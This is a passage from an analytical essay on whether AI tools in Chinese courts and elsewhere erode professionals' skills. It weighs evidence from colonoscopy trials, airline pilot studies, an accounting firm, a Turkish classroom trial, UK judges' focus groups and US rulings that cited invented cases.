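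A higher acceptance rate also doesn't mean better sentences, because acceptance measures agreement between a prosecutor and a judge, who may both be wrong. If past sentences were too harsh on the unemployed, software trained on them could recommend more such sentences, and judges used to that pattern would see nothing odd. Wu and Lin themselves warn that systems trained on biased rulings may entrench the bias. Faster cases could mean that officials wasted less time, or that they examined the evidence less carefully.

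Wu and Lin's fieldwork provides better evidence of influence on prosecutors, who found it very difficult to depart from the recommended sentence once they had seen it, even when the facts warranted a different one. The prosecutors' version of the system may also require a justification for an arrest made against its advice. In 87% of Chinese criminal cases, the defendant takes part in a procedure that offers leniency for a guilty plea, and prosecutors may show him the predicted sentence as they negotiate. A defendant who sees a prediction of three to five years may plead guilty in return for a recommendation of three. The judge who receives this agreement still has discretion, but the software has already influenced the case before her. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that anyone used it.

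### The courts' case for the software

The Supreme People's Court presents the software as a way to make justice more consistent, reduce corruption and save judges' time. Inconsistency is a real problem. The Jiangxi court reported that similar cases were getting different outcomes, and Papagianneas cites research that found rulings less consistent after judges gained more autonomy. A defendant who gets twice the sentence that a man in the next county got for a similar theft has good reason to want a deviation alert.

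But an alert makes sentences more uniform whether or not the differences between them were justified. Fan distinguishes formal uniformity, which judges reach because of supervision and appraisal, from coherence in principle, which sometimes requires departing from earlier rulings. Giving the ambulance driver four months would make the statistics look more consistent, though his case isn't really like the others.

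The argument about corruption is stronger than critics sometimes allow, because the platforms monitor leaders as well as judges. Under the older system, a court president could privately tell a judge how to decide a case. The intermediate court in Yibin, Sichuan province, bans such oral instructions. Its platform requires leaders to choose from a fixed list of measures, and records both their choice and any failure to respond to a flagged case. A judge under pressure from a corrupt superior might welcome this record. But research cited by Papagianneas found that leaders avoided registering their interventions and could dissuade judges from recording them, because they had so much influence over the judges' careers.

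The courts need to save time. After a reform cut the number of judges by 43%, about 120,000 remained to decide more than 20 million cases a year, over 160 each. Officials claim that smart courts have reduced the average judge's workload by more than a third. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that judges in Hainan province write judgments in 70% less time with AI assistance. That would reduce a judge's total work by 35%, in line with the national claim, if writing took up half of her working time, but by only 14% if it took up a fifth. The national figure is therefore possible, but it comes from the institution that promotes the system, and it doesn't show whether judges used the saved time to read files more carefully.

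### Is the software or the hierarchy to blame?

Chinese judges had little freedom from their superiors long before the courts had deviation alerts. Under the case-approval system, a judge's ruling in many cases had no effect until a court leader signed it. Papagianneas describes how a reform launched in 2015 removed leaders' power to approve rulings, required them to record their interventions and made judges responsible for their rulings for life. Research found that judges gained autonomy. Some leaders then became afraid to supervise at all because it might count as illegal interference, while others worried that they were losing control of sensitive cases.

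The platforms in Jiangxi and Yibin were a response to this. They identify cases that leaders should supervise, send them to those leaders and list the measures they may take. In Yibin, the system can also warn the court one level up. If a judge misses a deadline or makes another procedural error, it can freeze the case until a leader reviews it. Papagianneas argues that such systems help the party-state intervene where it sees its interests at stake, while leaving ordinary cases to legal rules. On this view, judges lose discretion because their superiors want control, and the software only makes that control easier. Fan similarly regards digital supervision as an extension of the old institutional logic.

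The history of similar-case search also counts against blaming the software. Zhang Qi's article on treating similar cases alike, *论类似案件应当类似审判*, cites a survey of ten pilot courts in Sichuan in 2011 and 2012, before the smart-court programme, in which 93.7% of judges said they habitually looked for similar cases. Pilot courts may have had unusually keen judges, and people may overstate their good habits. But Gu Peidong's *判例自发性运用现象的生成与效应* (2018) likewise describes judges and litigants turning to past rulings spontaneously, partly because courts had put so many judgments online and partly because it served their own interests. Searching for precedents does not by itself show that anyone has forced judges to depend on a machine.

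Precedents also help supervisors. In a later article, *效力抑或效用*, Gu (2022) lists more effective supervision among the benefits of using them. Professor Donald Clarke, replying to Yuan's account in a post on the Supreme People's Court Monitor, thought the practice resembled "a bureaucratic machine striving for error reduction" more than respect for precedent in a common-law country. One sign was that searchers did not consider cases more than three years old very important.

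Still, when supervision takes less time, it can cover many more cases. Suppose a division head oversees 20 judges who each decide 160 cases a year. At 15 minutes per judgment, reading all 3,200 would take him 800 hours. If an alert picks out 5% of them, he can read those 160 in 40 hours. Most Chinese cases are routine, and Papagianneas notes that a single judge generally decided these without review by superiors. Before the alerts, a division head would probably never have heard of the ambulance driver. The pressure may come from the hierarchy, but without the software much of it would never reach ordinary cases.

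The software can also change what leaders enforce. A division head who asks why the driver got two months may have no view of his own about ambulances. He asks because a model predicted four months and somebody set the threshold at 30%. If neither he nor the judge examines the prediction, both follow a standard that no judge or leader has considered for this kind of case.

### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

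The most direct test would vary who sees the alert. A province could randomly assign courts to three groups: one without alerts, one in which only the judge sees them, and one in which her division head sees them too. Suppose judges depart from the predicted sentence in 20% of cases without alerts, 18% with private alerts, and 8% when the division head also sees them. The advice would then account for two percentage points of the fall and supervision for ten. If the rate were instead 8% in both groups with alerts, the advice would account for the whole fall.

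Researchers could also learn something from existing sentences, because the Jiangsu platform uses a fixed threshold. A judge who wants to avoid involving her superiors only has to move her sentence just inside it. If the software predicts ten months and the threshold is 30%, such judges' sentences would bunch at seven and thirteen months. A judge who trusts the prediction, or whose estimate it has anchored, would move closer to ten, even if her original sentence was within the permitted range. Researchers would need the published judgments and the software's predictions, which probably only the courts and their suppliers have.

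The timing of changes could also help show whether hierarchy or software explains the loss of discretion. If hierarchy does, sentences for similar crimes should have varied little under the case-approval system, more after 2015, and less again once court leaders began to receive alerts. If software alone does, sentences should have become more uniform once judges began to see predictions, even in courts whose leaders did not see them. Researchers would have to compare courts that adopted the tools at different times, because China was also centralising control over its courts in other ways.

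Neither Luo's fieldwork nor the official reports Papagianneas studied can settle the matter. Luo describes pressure from alerts and leaders together, and Papagianneas says the reports do not show how the platforms affect judges' behaviour. For now, supervision is the better-supported explanation of why Chinese judges would follow an alert they disagree with, because the pressure existed before the software and the official documents describe supervision as one of the software's purposes.

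If that explanation is right, the Chinese evidence supports Zhang's warning about a gradual loss of free will less than it first appears to. A judge who imposes four months because her division head is watching can still see why two would be fairer. Her court could restore her discretion by no longer sending him the alerts, unless years of imposing four months have led her to stop asking about the ambulance.

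## Whether professionals lose skills they hand to machines

A judge who has imposed the predicted sentence for years may have lost the ability to work out a fairer one, or she may only have lost the habit of trying. Only the first would support Premise 3, that judges lose the ability to decide unaided or never gain it. The best evidence on such losses comes from other people whose work machines have partly taken over, mainly doctors, airline pilots and accountants, and from experiments with people who are still learning.

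### Lost, never learned or no longer needed

A decline in a professional's work counts as deskilling only if a machine has caused her to lose an ability. If a doctor's eyesight fades with age, she gets worse at spotting growths on a screen, but no machine has deskilled her. Another doctor may be able to spot growths as well as ever, but look less carefully because she is used to a computer pointing them out. She isn't deskilled either, because she still has the skill, although her patients may come to the same harm. A reminder that the computer is off might restore her performance, whereas a deskilled doctor would need retraining.

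Never-skilling, in which someone never learns a skill because a machine does the work, is harder to notice than the loss of a skill. A trainee accountant whose firm uses software to calculate depreciation, the yearly fall in the value of machines and buildings, may work there for ten years without learning to calculate it herself. Her work never gets worse, so the firm's records show no problem. To discover what she can't do, someone would have to compare her with accountants who trained without the software. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) uses one term for both problems, but an accountant who once knew the method can refresh her memory, while the trainee has to learn it from the beginning.

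Some skills stop mattering. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the examples of joined-up handwriting, which typing has replaced, and changing gear by hand. In a letter about AI in medicine, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a related change, skill reallocation, in which a tool reliably takes over part of a task and doctors practise that part less and give more attention to the rest. They consider this dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is missing or misleading.

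Whether losing a skill is harmless depends on whether anyone still needs it to notice the machine's mistakes or take over from it. A driver can tell that her automatic gearbox has failed without knowing how to use a manual one. A machine can also make only part of a skill obsolete. An accountant can safely forget how to do long division, but she is answerable for the figures in any tax return she signs, so she needs to know where they come from and should notice when a total is ten times too large.

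### What a test has to measure

To tell whether a tool has weakened people's skills, researchers need to measure their work before they get the tool and again once it is taken away, and compare the change with that of a group that never had it. Suppose doctors find growths in 30% of patients before they get a tool and in 24% later, with the tool switched off. Over the same months, the rate among doctors who never had the tool falls from 30% to 27%. The tool then accounts for only three of the six percentage points. Without the comparison group, researchers would attribute all six to the tool. If they had only the later rates, 24% and 27%, they couldn't rule out that weaker doctors had been keener to get the tool.

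An earlier measurement of skill matters less with beginners, because researchers can randomly assign them to learn with or without a tool, then test everyone without it.

The timing of the test also matters. If doctors use a tool on Mondays and researchers test them without it on Tuesdays, the results also reflect any habit of waiting for the tool's help. Testing them several months after the tool is removed better shows whether they have lost an ability. Hardly any studies of working professionals meet all these conditions.

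### Doctors with the software switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen as she works. Hospitals judge doctors partly by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, because doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software was then active on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the period of about three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after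 the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

Before the software was introduced, the clinicians found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). That is equivalent to finding adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 16 to 105). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill in this way.

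The Polish study measured doctors' unaided work before and after AI was introduced, but it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients also differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop in the detection rate remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

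Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the two groups of patients probably still differed in other ways, and notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. This is a serious gap, because the centres were doing nearly twice as many examinations, and doctors who hurry may miss more.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, compared with 28.4% before they had any software. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had got worse and that the software made up for only part of the decline. If so, earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with the unaided work of doctors who had already come to rely on it. But detection rates with and without AI would also have fallen if the later patients had fewer adenomas, and the study can't fully separate these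 explanations.

Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. The study counted 734 examinations with AI, about 39 per doctor, though the doctors also did some that it did not count. That seems too little exposure to erase an ability built over thousands of examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when AI was helping them. In another, doctors detected fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two colleagues say they designed it to generate hypotheses, not definitive conclusions.

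A later Norwegian trial tested whether doctors lost skill after they stopped using the software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth) of five millimetres or more.

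| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. Neither they nor the more experienced doctors performed significantly better or worse after they stopped using AI than before they started.

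This does not rule out a modest loss. Given the margin of error, the experienced doctors' final detection rate could have been anywhere from about 23% to 31%, so the trial could have missed a drop of five percentage points. The software also hadn't raised their detection rate, which may mean that they largely ignored it and so were unlikely to become dependent on it. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

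The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the software. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase. A comparison group that never used AI would have helped, but the trial had none.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results differ because the Polish doctors working without AI were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If the main problem is a habit of waiting for the software's marks, that habit could fade once the marks no longer appear. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different software and measured detection differently.

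A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, described in the Norwegian paper, found no decline in doctors' unaided detection of adenomas after the software arrived. Doctors who were already good at finding them improved faster, while the weaker ones showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about that study, calls the result reassuring. But doctors can improve a good deal in three years for other reasons, so the study doesn't show that the software caused the improvement.

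### What pilots forget

Research on pilots suggests that some skills last much longer than others. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published an experiment in which they trained people to fly by instruments until they were proficient, then tested them after four months without flying. The trainees could still read the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

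Those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots fly regularly but leave much of the flying to automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took away different kinds of automation. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, most of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which calculates the route and tracks progress along it.

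The pilots had mostly kept their ability to control the aircraft. During the arrival, each had to keep to three courses, three altitudes and three speeds. With the autopilot on, the 16 pilots together made no significant course errors, one altitude error and four speed errors. Flying by hand, without the display that tells pilots how to steer, they made one course error, five altitude errors and seven speed errors. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying this way.

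The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the computer. All of them had learned to navigate with conventional radio equipment, and all but one could still tune it correctly, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next. Only one pilot got through the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant navigation error. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from their chart, and three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach.

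Casner and colleagues also switched off the warning system without telling the pilots, then made some instruments give false readings. When the false reading came from an altimeter, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 still followed that altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. Five of those 12 had not checked the cockpit's other altimeters, which were working. The pilots evidently found it easier to recognise that an instrument looked odd than to work out what to do about it.

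The study doesn't prove that automation caused these errors, because it didn't test the same pilots earlier or compare them with pilots who had used less automation. The copilot in the simulator carried out instructions but gave no advice, so the pilots had less help than on a real flight. However, the 1971 experiment tested people before and after a break and found the same difference between handling the aircraft and thinking about the flight, which makes the two studies more convincing together than either is alone.

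Manual skills can also decline with disuse. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study as evidence that too much automation weakens pilots' manual flying, and Casner and colleagues themselves describe the pilots in their study as somewhat rusty.

### Bainbridge's irony

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* why automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate work partly because they regard people as unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they can't automate, including handling rare failures. A person who takes over in an emergency needs more skill than ordinary work requires, yet she has had less practice because the machine has been doing the ordinary work.

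Suppose a worker used to handle 500 cases a year, 25 of them difficult, and a machine takes over the other 475. She still sees as many difficult cases as before, so she loses something only if the routine cases taught her things she needs for the difficult ones. For example, a pilot who tracks her position on every ordinary flight is practising what she will have to do when the computer fails. In other work, the difficult cases may need quite different skills, and a worker might get better at them by spending the time saved on them. Braverman's critics have made a similar point about the effect of machines on skilled labour.

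Bainbridge also doubted that people could watch a reliable machine attentively for long. To test this in the 747 pilots, Casner and colleagues asked them every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating, and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the differences between pilots. Their skills may have decayed because they had stopped following what the computer did. But some people may just be less attentive, and would daydream more and make more mistakes however much automation they had used.

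More practice can remedy skill loss only if it is the right kind. Pilots who said their airline's training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings handled the false readings no better than the other pilots did. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures and so does not prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones.

Bainbridge also foresaw a problem when the first people to supervise an automated system retire. They learned the work by doing it by hand, and their successors may never get that chance. An organisation could therefore run an automated system safely for decades while losing the knowledge that made it safe as its older staff left.

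### The accountants who had to relearn their work

Office work can produce the same problem. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe an accounting firm in northern Europe, with nearly 1,000 employees, that had used a program for seven years to manage clients' fixed assets (long-lived possessions such as machinery). The work is complicated in that country because companies calculate depreciation differently for their accounts and for tax. If nobody reconciles the two sets of figures, the gap can grow for years until it is very hard to trace.

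The firm then dropped the program to simplify its computer systems, although its automation had seemed to work. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper evidently about the same firm, calls it "seemingly effective". Three experienced accountants told the researchers they were struggling to do the work without the program. One said she felt uncertain about how to carry out the task. Another remarked that people who have automation don't "contemplate the deep origin of things".

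The researchers explain this as a vicious circle. The more the accountants relied on the software, the less they thought about what it was doing, kept up their own knowledge or checked its results. As they understood less, they had to rely on it more. Neither the accountants nor their managers necessarily noticed, because the work still got done. The researchers compare this to drinking coffee instead of sleeping properly, which works in the short run but makes a person who keeps doing it more tired and in need of more coffee.

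Unlike the experiments, the study traces how a loss of skill could develop over several years, but it didn't measure anyone's skill. It relies on 25 interviews with 16 people, some of them managers at the company that sold the software, and on the accountants' memories of how they used to work. The accountants also had a reason to complain, because losing the program had increased their workload, and some of their trouble may have come from unfamiliar new software. Their difficulty was probably real, though, because the firm made them relearn the work, a laborious process.

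The automation may still have been worth the loss of skill. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered automation highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. If the software saved a great deal of work for seven years, a few difficult months would not cancel out that benefit. The firm could have kept most of the benefit and lost less knowledge if its accountants had occasionally done some of the work by hand.

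Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite studies suggesting that heavy use of decision aids can erode the skills of even very experienced auditors. Auditing may be closer to legal work than flying is, since an auditor also applies complicated rules to documents and is responsible for the conclusion.

### Learning with the answer at hand

The clearest evidence of harm to learners comes from a randomised trial in mathematics classes, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) and later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The trial took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023 and involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four 90-minute sessions, some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot,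 some with a version that acted as a tutor, and some with neither.

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than pupils who practised without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later test. The 2024 preprint *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* says pupils tried to use the chatbot as a "crutch". They could finish the exercises without learning how to do them.

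The tutor version gave hints but not answers. For every 10 practice problems that pupils without AI solved, those with the ordinary chatbot solved about 15 and those with the tutor about 23. On the test, pupils who had used the tutor did as well as those who had practised without AI, so the tutor avoided the harm but did not help pupils learn more. A teacher who judged learning by completed exercises would have overestimated how much the tutor's users had learned.

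The pupils who used AI, even the high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work. A court or law firm therefore couldn't rely on asking trainees whether a tool was hindering their learning.

The trial had a large sample, random assignment and an unaided test, so it is much stronger evidence of cause than the studies of doctors and pilots. But it covered only a few weeks of mathematics at one school and used a chatbot that is now old. Adults who expect to use a skill for the rest of their careers may also work harder than students do to understand the answers they get.

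*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which software developers did tasks with a programming library, a collection of ready-made code, that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant understood the library less well afterwards and were worse at reading code and finding errors in it. On average, they were not significantly faster. Developers who handed over the whole task learned little, but others who used the assistant in ways that kept them thinking about the problem learned about as much as people without it.

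Checking an AI tool's code requires reading it and finding errors. If people develop these skills less when the tool writes code for them, they will be less able to supervise the tool later. The experiment measured what developers had learned about one library soon after using it, so it does not show whether they would have caught up after months of work.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI to doctors who had learned without it, and concluded that training with AI improved the quality of doctors' later work. Detection software may teach by showing trainees what a growth looks like as it appears on the screen. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so one or two unusually good trainees could have changed the result.

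The game of Go provides stronger evidence that a machine can make experts better. Shin and colleagues (2023) examined players' moves over several decades and found that their decisions improved after programs appeared that could beat any human. Players also tried more new moves, and these tended to be better than before. The study had no comparison group of professionals who never encountered the programs, and easier access to opponents and game records may have contributed. Still, players make these decisions without a program's help, so the finding is about their own skill.

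A Go player has to choose her own moves in a match, however much she studies with a program. Afterwards she can compare her moves with the program's and work out why the program's were better. The Turkish pupils who used the ordinary chatbot could get the answer before trying to work it out themselves. This difference probably matters more than the machine's ability, because the Go programs were far better at Go than the chatbot was at mathematics.

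An AI tool could help or harm a professional's skills, depending on how she uses it. A trainee who drafts an argument and then asks the tool to criticise it gets both practice and feedback. If she asks the tool for a draft first, she may get a better document that day but learn less about writing one. The finished document may not show which she did, so her employer would need to look at how she used the tool.

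### How long the losses last

Most of these studies are too short to show the gradual and lasting loss that Zhang warned about. The Polish researchers looked at about three months of work after AI was introduced. The Turkish pupils had four practice sessions, and the programmers learned one library. The Norwegian trial lasted three and a half years, but each doctor spent only part of that time using AI and part working after its removal. The Go players and the accountants had the technology for years, but nobody had assigned similar people to work without it.

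A short study may end before a slow loss of skill appears, and it can also make a temporary lapse look permanent. If the Polish doctors had only become less attentive, they might have recovered within weeks of giving up the software. The Norwegian results are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because nobody tested those doctors unaided while they were still using AI on other days.

The accountants had to relearn the task, as simply going back to work without the program did not restore their skill. The published interviews do not show how long each took to regain their former standard. Recovery was at least possible for people who had once done the job, but a newcomer who had only used the program would have had no earlier knowledge to draw on.

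Aviation regulators require more frequent practice for some kinds of flying than for others. Casner and colleagues say that pilots may go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight, as long as they carry no passengers. To fly by instruments, which demands more mental work, they can have been inactive for no more than six months. But these rules only limit how long a pilot can go without flying, so someone who flies every week with the computer switched on can satisfy them without ever practising the tasks it performs.

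Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule regular work or simulations with the AI switched off, and to measure performance separately with and without it. This could prevent skill loss and show whether any is happening. A hospital could assign some doctors to one AI-free day a week and others to one a month, then test both groups without AI every year. If the doctors with fewer AI-free days fell behind, the hospital would know that one day a month was too little. It would also have to test new doctors who had trained with AI from the start, because their results could stay steady at a level their older colleagues would consider poor.

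## Whether judging is a skill that would decay

A hospital can test a doctor's unaided work by counting the growths she finds. Courts have no similar measure for judges. Judging also combines several skills, and a judge might lose some and keep others. Premise 3, that judges lose the ability to decide unaided or never gain it, may therefore hold for only part of the job.

### The parts of the work

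In *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen describe focus groups they held in 2025 with 12 UK judges, five of them Supreme Court justices. The judges' accounts of their work covered ten categories, including meetings and speeches. Deciding a case consists of finding the law, putting the facts in order, assessing witnesses, weighing the considerations on each side and writing reasons. Any of these skills could weaken if judges stopped practising it, and the loss could go unnoticed if nobody discovered their mistakes.

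| Part of the work | How often a judge does it | Would she learn of a mistake? | Tools that do some of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the law | Whenever the parties dispute a point of law | Often, because the losing side can look up the same rulings | Search tools, chatbots |
| Ordering the facts | In almost every case | Often, because the parties know the file | Summaries and timelines |
| Assessing witnesses | At contested hearings, and rarely on appeal | Hardly ever | Few |
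| Weighing | Whenever the law leaves her a choice | Only if an appeal court finds the result unreasonable | Risk scores, predicted sentences |
| Writing reasons | Whenever she gives a written judgment | Sometimes, if an appeal judge spots a gap | Drafting tools |

If a judge became bad at finding precedents, the lawyers who lost because of it would have a strong reason to tell an appeal court. If she became bad at weighing the factors in a case, her sentences might drift by a month or two, and no one could show that any of them was wrong. Courts would therefore notice a decline in research much sooner than the decline in judgement that worries Zhang.

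Judges may have less skill to lose in assessing witnesses than they think. A judge can hear witnesses for twenty years without finding out which of them lied, so experience could make her more confident without making her more accurate. Software also does little of this work so far. A judge who mostly hears cases involving witnesses told Solovey and colleagues that finding the facts was the main part of the job in the county court, and firmly considered it a task for humans.

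The parts of judging also depend on one another. One of the UK judges feared that people would stop going to the source documents, where a reader sometimes comes across something that doesn't fit. Suppose a worker sues after falling from a ladder, and software produces a timeline of the accident, the complaint and the claim. The file also contains an invoice showing that the employer replaced the ladder the next morning, but the timeline leaves it out. A judge who reads only the timeline can't take the invoice into account, however good she is at weighing evidence.

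But another judge in the study would gladly hand this work over. This judge estimates that three-quarters of an English judgment consists of facts, statutes, earlier cases and the parties' arguments, and that software could write all of that and leave the judge to add the decision. The two views may differ because they come from different courts. On appeal, a lower court has already found the facts, so software may spare the judge the tedium of setting them out again. In a county court, however, it would take over work that the judge needs to practise.

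### Writing as part of deciding

Some judges regard writing reasons as part of reaching a decision. One told Solovey and colleagues that a critical part of writing "the clever bit of a judgement" is thinking the result through. On this view, a judge can think a conclusion is right after the hearing, then find when she writes out every step that one has no support.

For example, a landlord sues to evict a tenant for subletting without permission, and the judge leaves the hearing thinking the landlord should win. To write her reasons, she has to say when he learned of the subtenant. The file shows that he knew in March but kept accepting rent until September, which may mean he gave up his legal right to object, so she changes her mind. If she had instead asked a language model to write reasons for ruling in the landlord's favor, it could have produced a fluent judgment that never connected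 the two dates.

Three American judges told the Washington Post, for Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, that they decide how to rule before they have AI draft anything. They were Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey of federal judges; Samantha Jessner of the Los Angeles County Superior Court; and Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida. But if judges test a decision by writing it out, these three are giving the software decisions they have not yet tested.

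Rodriguez reduces this risk by having AI draft rulings only sometimes, and in areas of law he knows particularly well. A judge who has written forty rulings on the same question has probably already found most of the gaps, though she could still miss a fact that makes the forty-first case different.

Rodriguez also uses AI long before he decides. It gives him a timeline of the case and the parties' claims, and he may ask it for questions to put to a lawyer or for weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. In a hypothetical age discrimination case, he would upload all the evidence and ask for statements that appear discriminatory. He says he does his own preparation and the tool is "just an extra set of eyes". That is fair if he also reads the transcripts himself. If a judge read only the passages the software picked out, the software would have shaped her decision, even if she made that decision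 before asking for a draft.

Writing can't be essential to every decision, because judges give many rulings aloud straight after a hearing and use templates for routine orders. Discussion can also expose a gap, and the UK Supreme Court justices meet before and after each hearing to compare views. Patterson edits his drafts, adding facts and case law. An editor who tests each step may notice that something is missing, though an omitted fact is harder to spot than a false statement.

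How much writing matters depends on how often it changes the result. Courts could measure this by having judges record a provisional decision before they write. Suppose judges who write their own reasons change the result in five cases out of 100, and judges who edit an AI draft do so in one. Drafting tools would then, in four cases out of 100, leave in place a first impression that writing would have overturned. A separate panel would have to assess whether the changes were improvements. In the meantime, a judge could keep much of the benefit by writing a page of reasons herself before she asks for a draft.

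### What judges say about losing skill

Deskilling came up several times in the UK focus groups. One judge worried that quite junior colleagues who used AI to generate model answers all the time would not acquire or practise the skills they need to criticise those answers. Several participants had tried chatbots on cases they knew well and received plausible but badly wrong accounts. One chatbot evidently had the right case but reported the opposite of what the court had decided, and the judge caught the error only because they already knew the case.

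American judges have issued similar warnings. Schlegel, in *The Spice Must Flow*, compares the legal profession with the rulers in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, who rely on an order of advisers until they can't act without them. The essay's best-known phrase, about legal instincts "dulled by disuse", refers to lawyers, but Schlegel also warns that the wisdom judges build up over years on the bench could become obsolete.

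In *Avoiding the Third Rail of Legal AI*, Artigliere (2025), a retired Florida judge, regards invented citations as a manageable risk because people can check them. He worries more that lawyers and judges who hand over their writing to AI will lose the trial and error from which good judgement develops. Although he has this concern, he uses generative AI every day, and a note below the article discloses that it helped him with the piece.

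These judges have long experience, but none of them describes a particular colleague who lost an ability. The UK sample was also small and senior, with 11 of the 12 judges sitting in the High Court or above. Each session lasted an hour. The researchers don't attribute quotations, so readers can't tell how many judges shared a given worry. Rodriguez, Jessner and Patterson report no loss of skill, but people are bad at assessing their own skills, as the Turkish pupils showed when they overestimated their learning.

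The judiciary could also become less able even if no judge lost any skill. One UK participant pointed out that lawyers who join the High Court usually take a very large pay cut. They accept it partly because the work is interesting, and fewer might apply if software took over the interesting part.

None of this testimony includes a measurement of how well judges work unaided, let alone one repeated over several years. A UK judge suggested a randomised trial in which half the judges would have AI assistance, and researchers would compare how often each group's decisions went to appeal. Another participant objected that it would take 500 years to generate enough data. The time needed depends on how many judgments the court issues. If appeal courts overturn 2% of judgments, researchers would need about 14,000 judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.5%. A court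 that issues 50 judgments a year would take 560 years to produce that many for both groups, but one that issues 5,000 would take less than six. Even then, the trial would measure how judges perform with the tool, whereas premise 3 is about how they would perform without it.

### Rulings that cite invented cases

Two American federal judges issued error-ridden rulings within three weeks of each other in the summer of 2025. One of them, Julien Neals of New Jersey, later withdrew his opinion. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* reports that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research. Senator Chuck Grassley noted in a letter to Neals that the defendants' lawyers had found the errors.

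The other was Henry Wingate in Mississippi, whose law clerk used the AI program Perplexity to help draft an order. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the two rulings between them misquoted state law and referred to people who did not appear in the case.

Judges Neals and Wingate each wrote to the senator that staff had put an early draft on the public record before the usual reviews, which include checking citations. If so, the rulings show that someone skipped a check, not that anyone had forgotten how to look up a case, which takes a minute or two and very little skill.

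But that is the judges' own account, and it is more favorable to them than some alternatives. Route Fifty's *Federal judge in Mississippi admits staff used AI to draft inaccurate order* (2025) reports that Wingate at first called the errors "clerical" and refused to explain them. He also declined to restore the faulty order to the public record, which makes it harder for outsiders to determine what went wrong.

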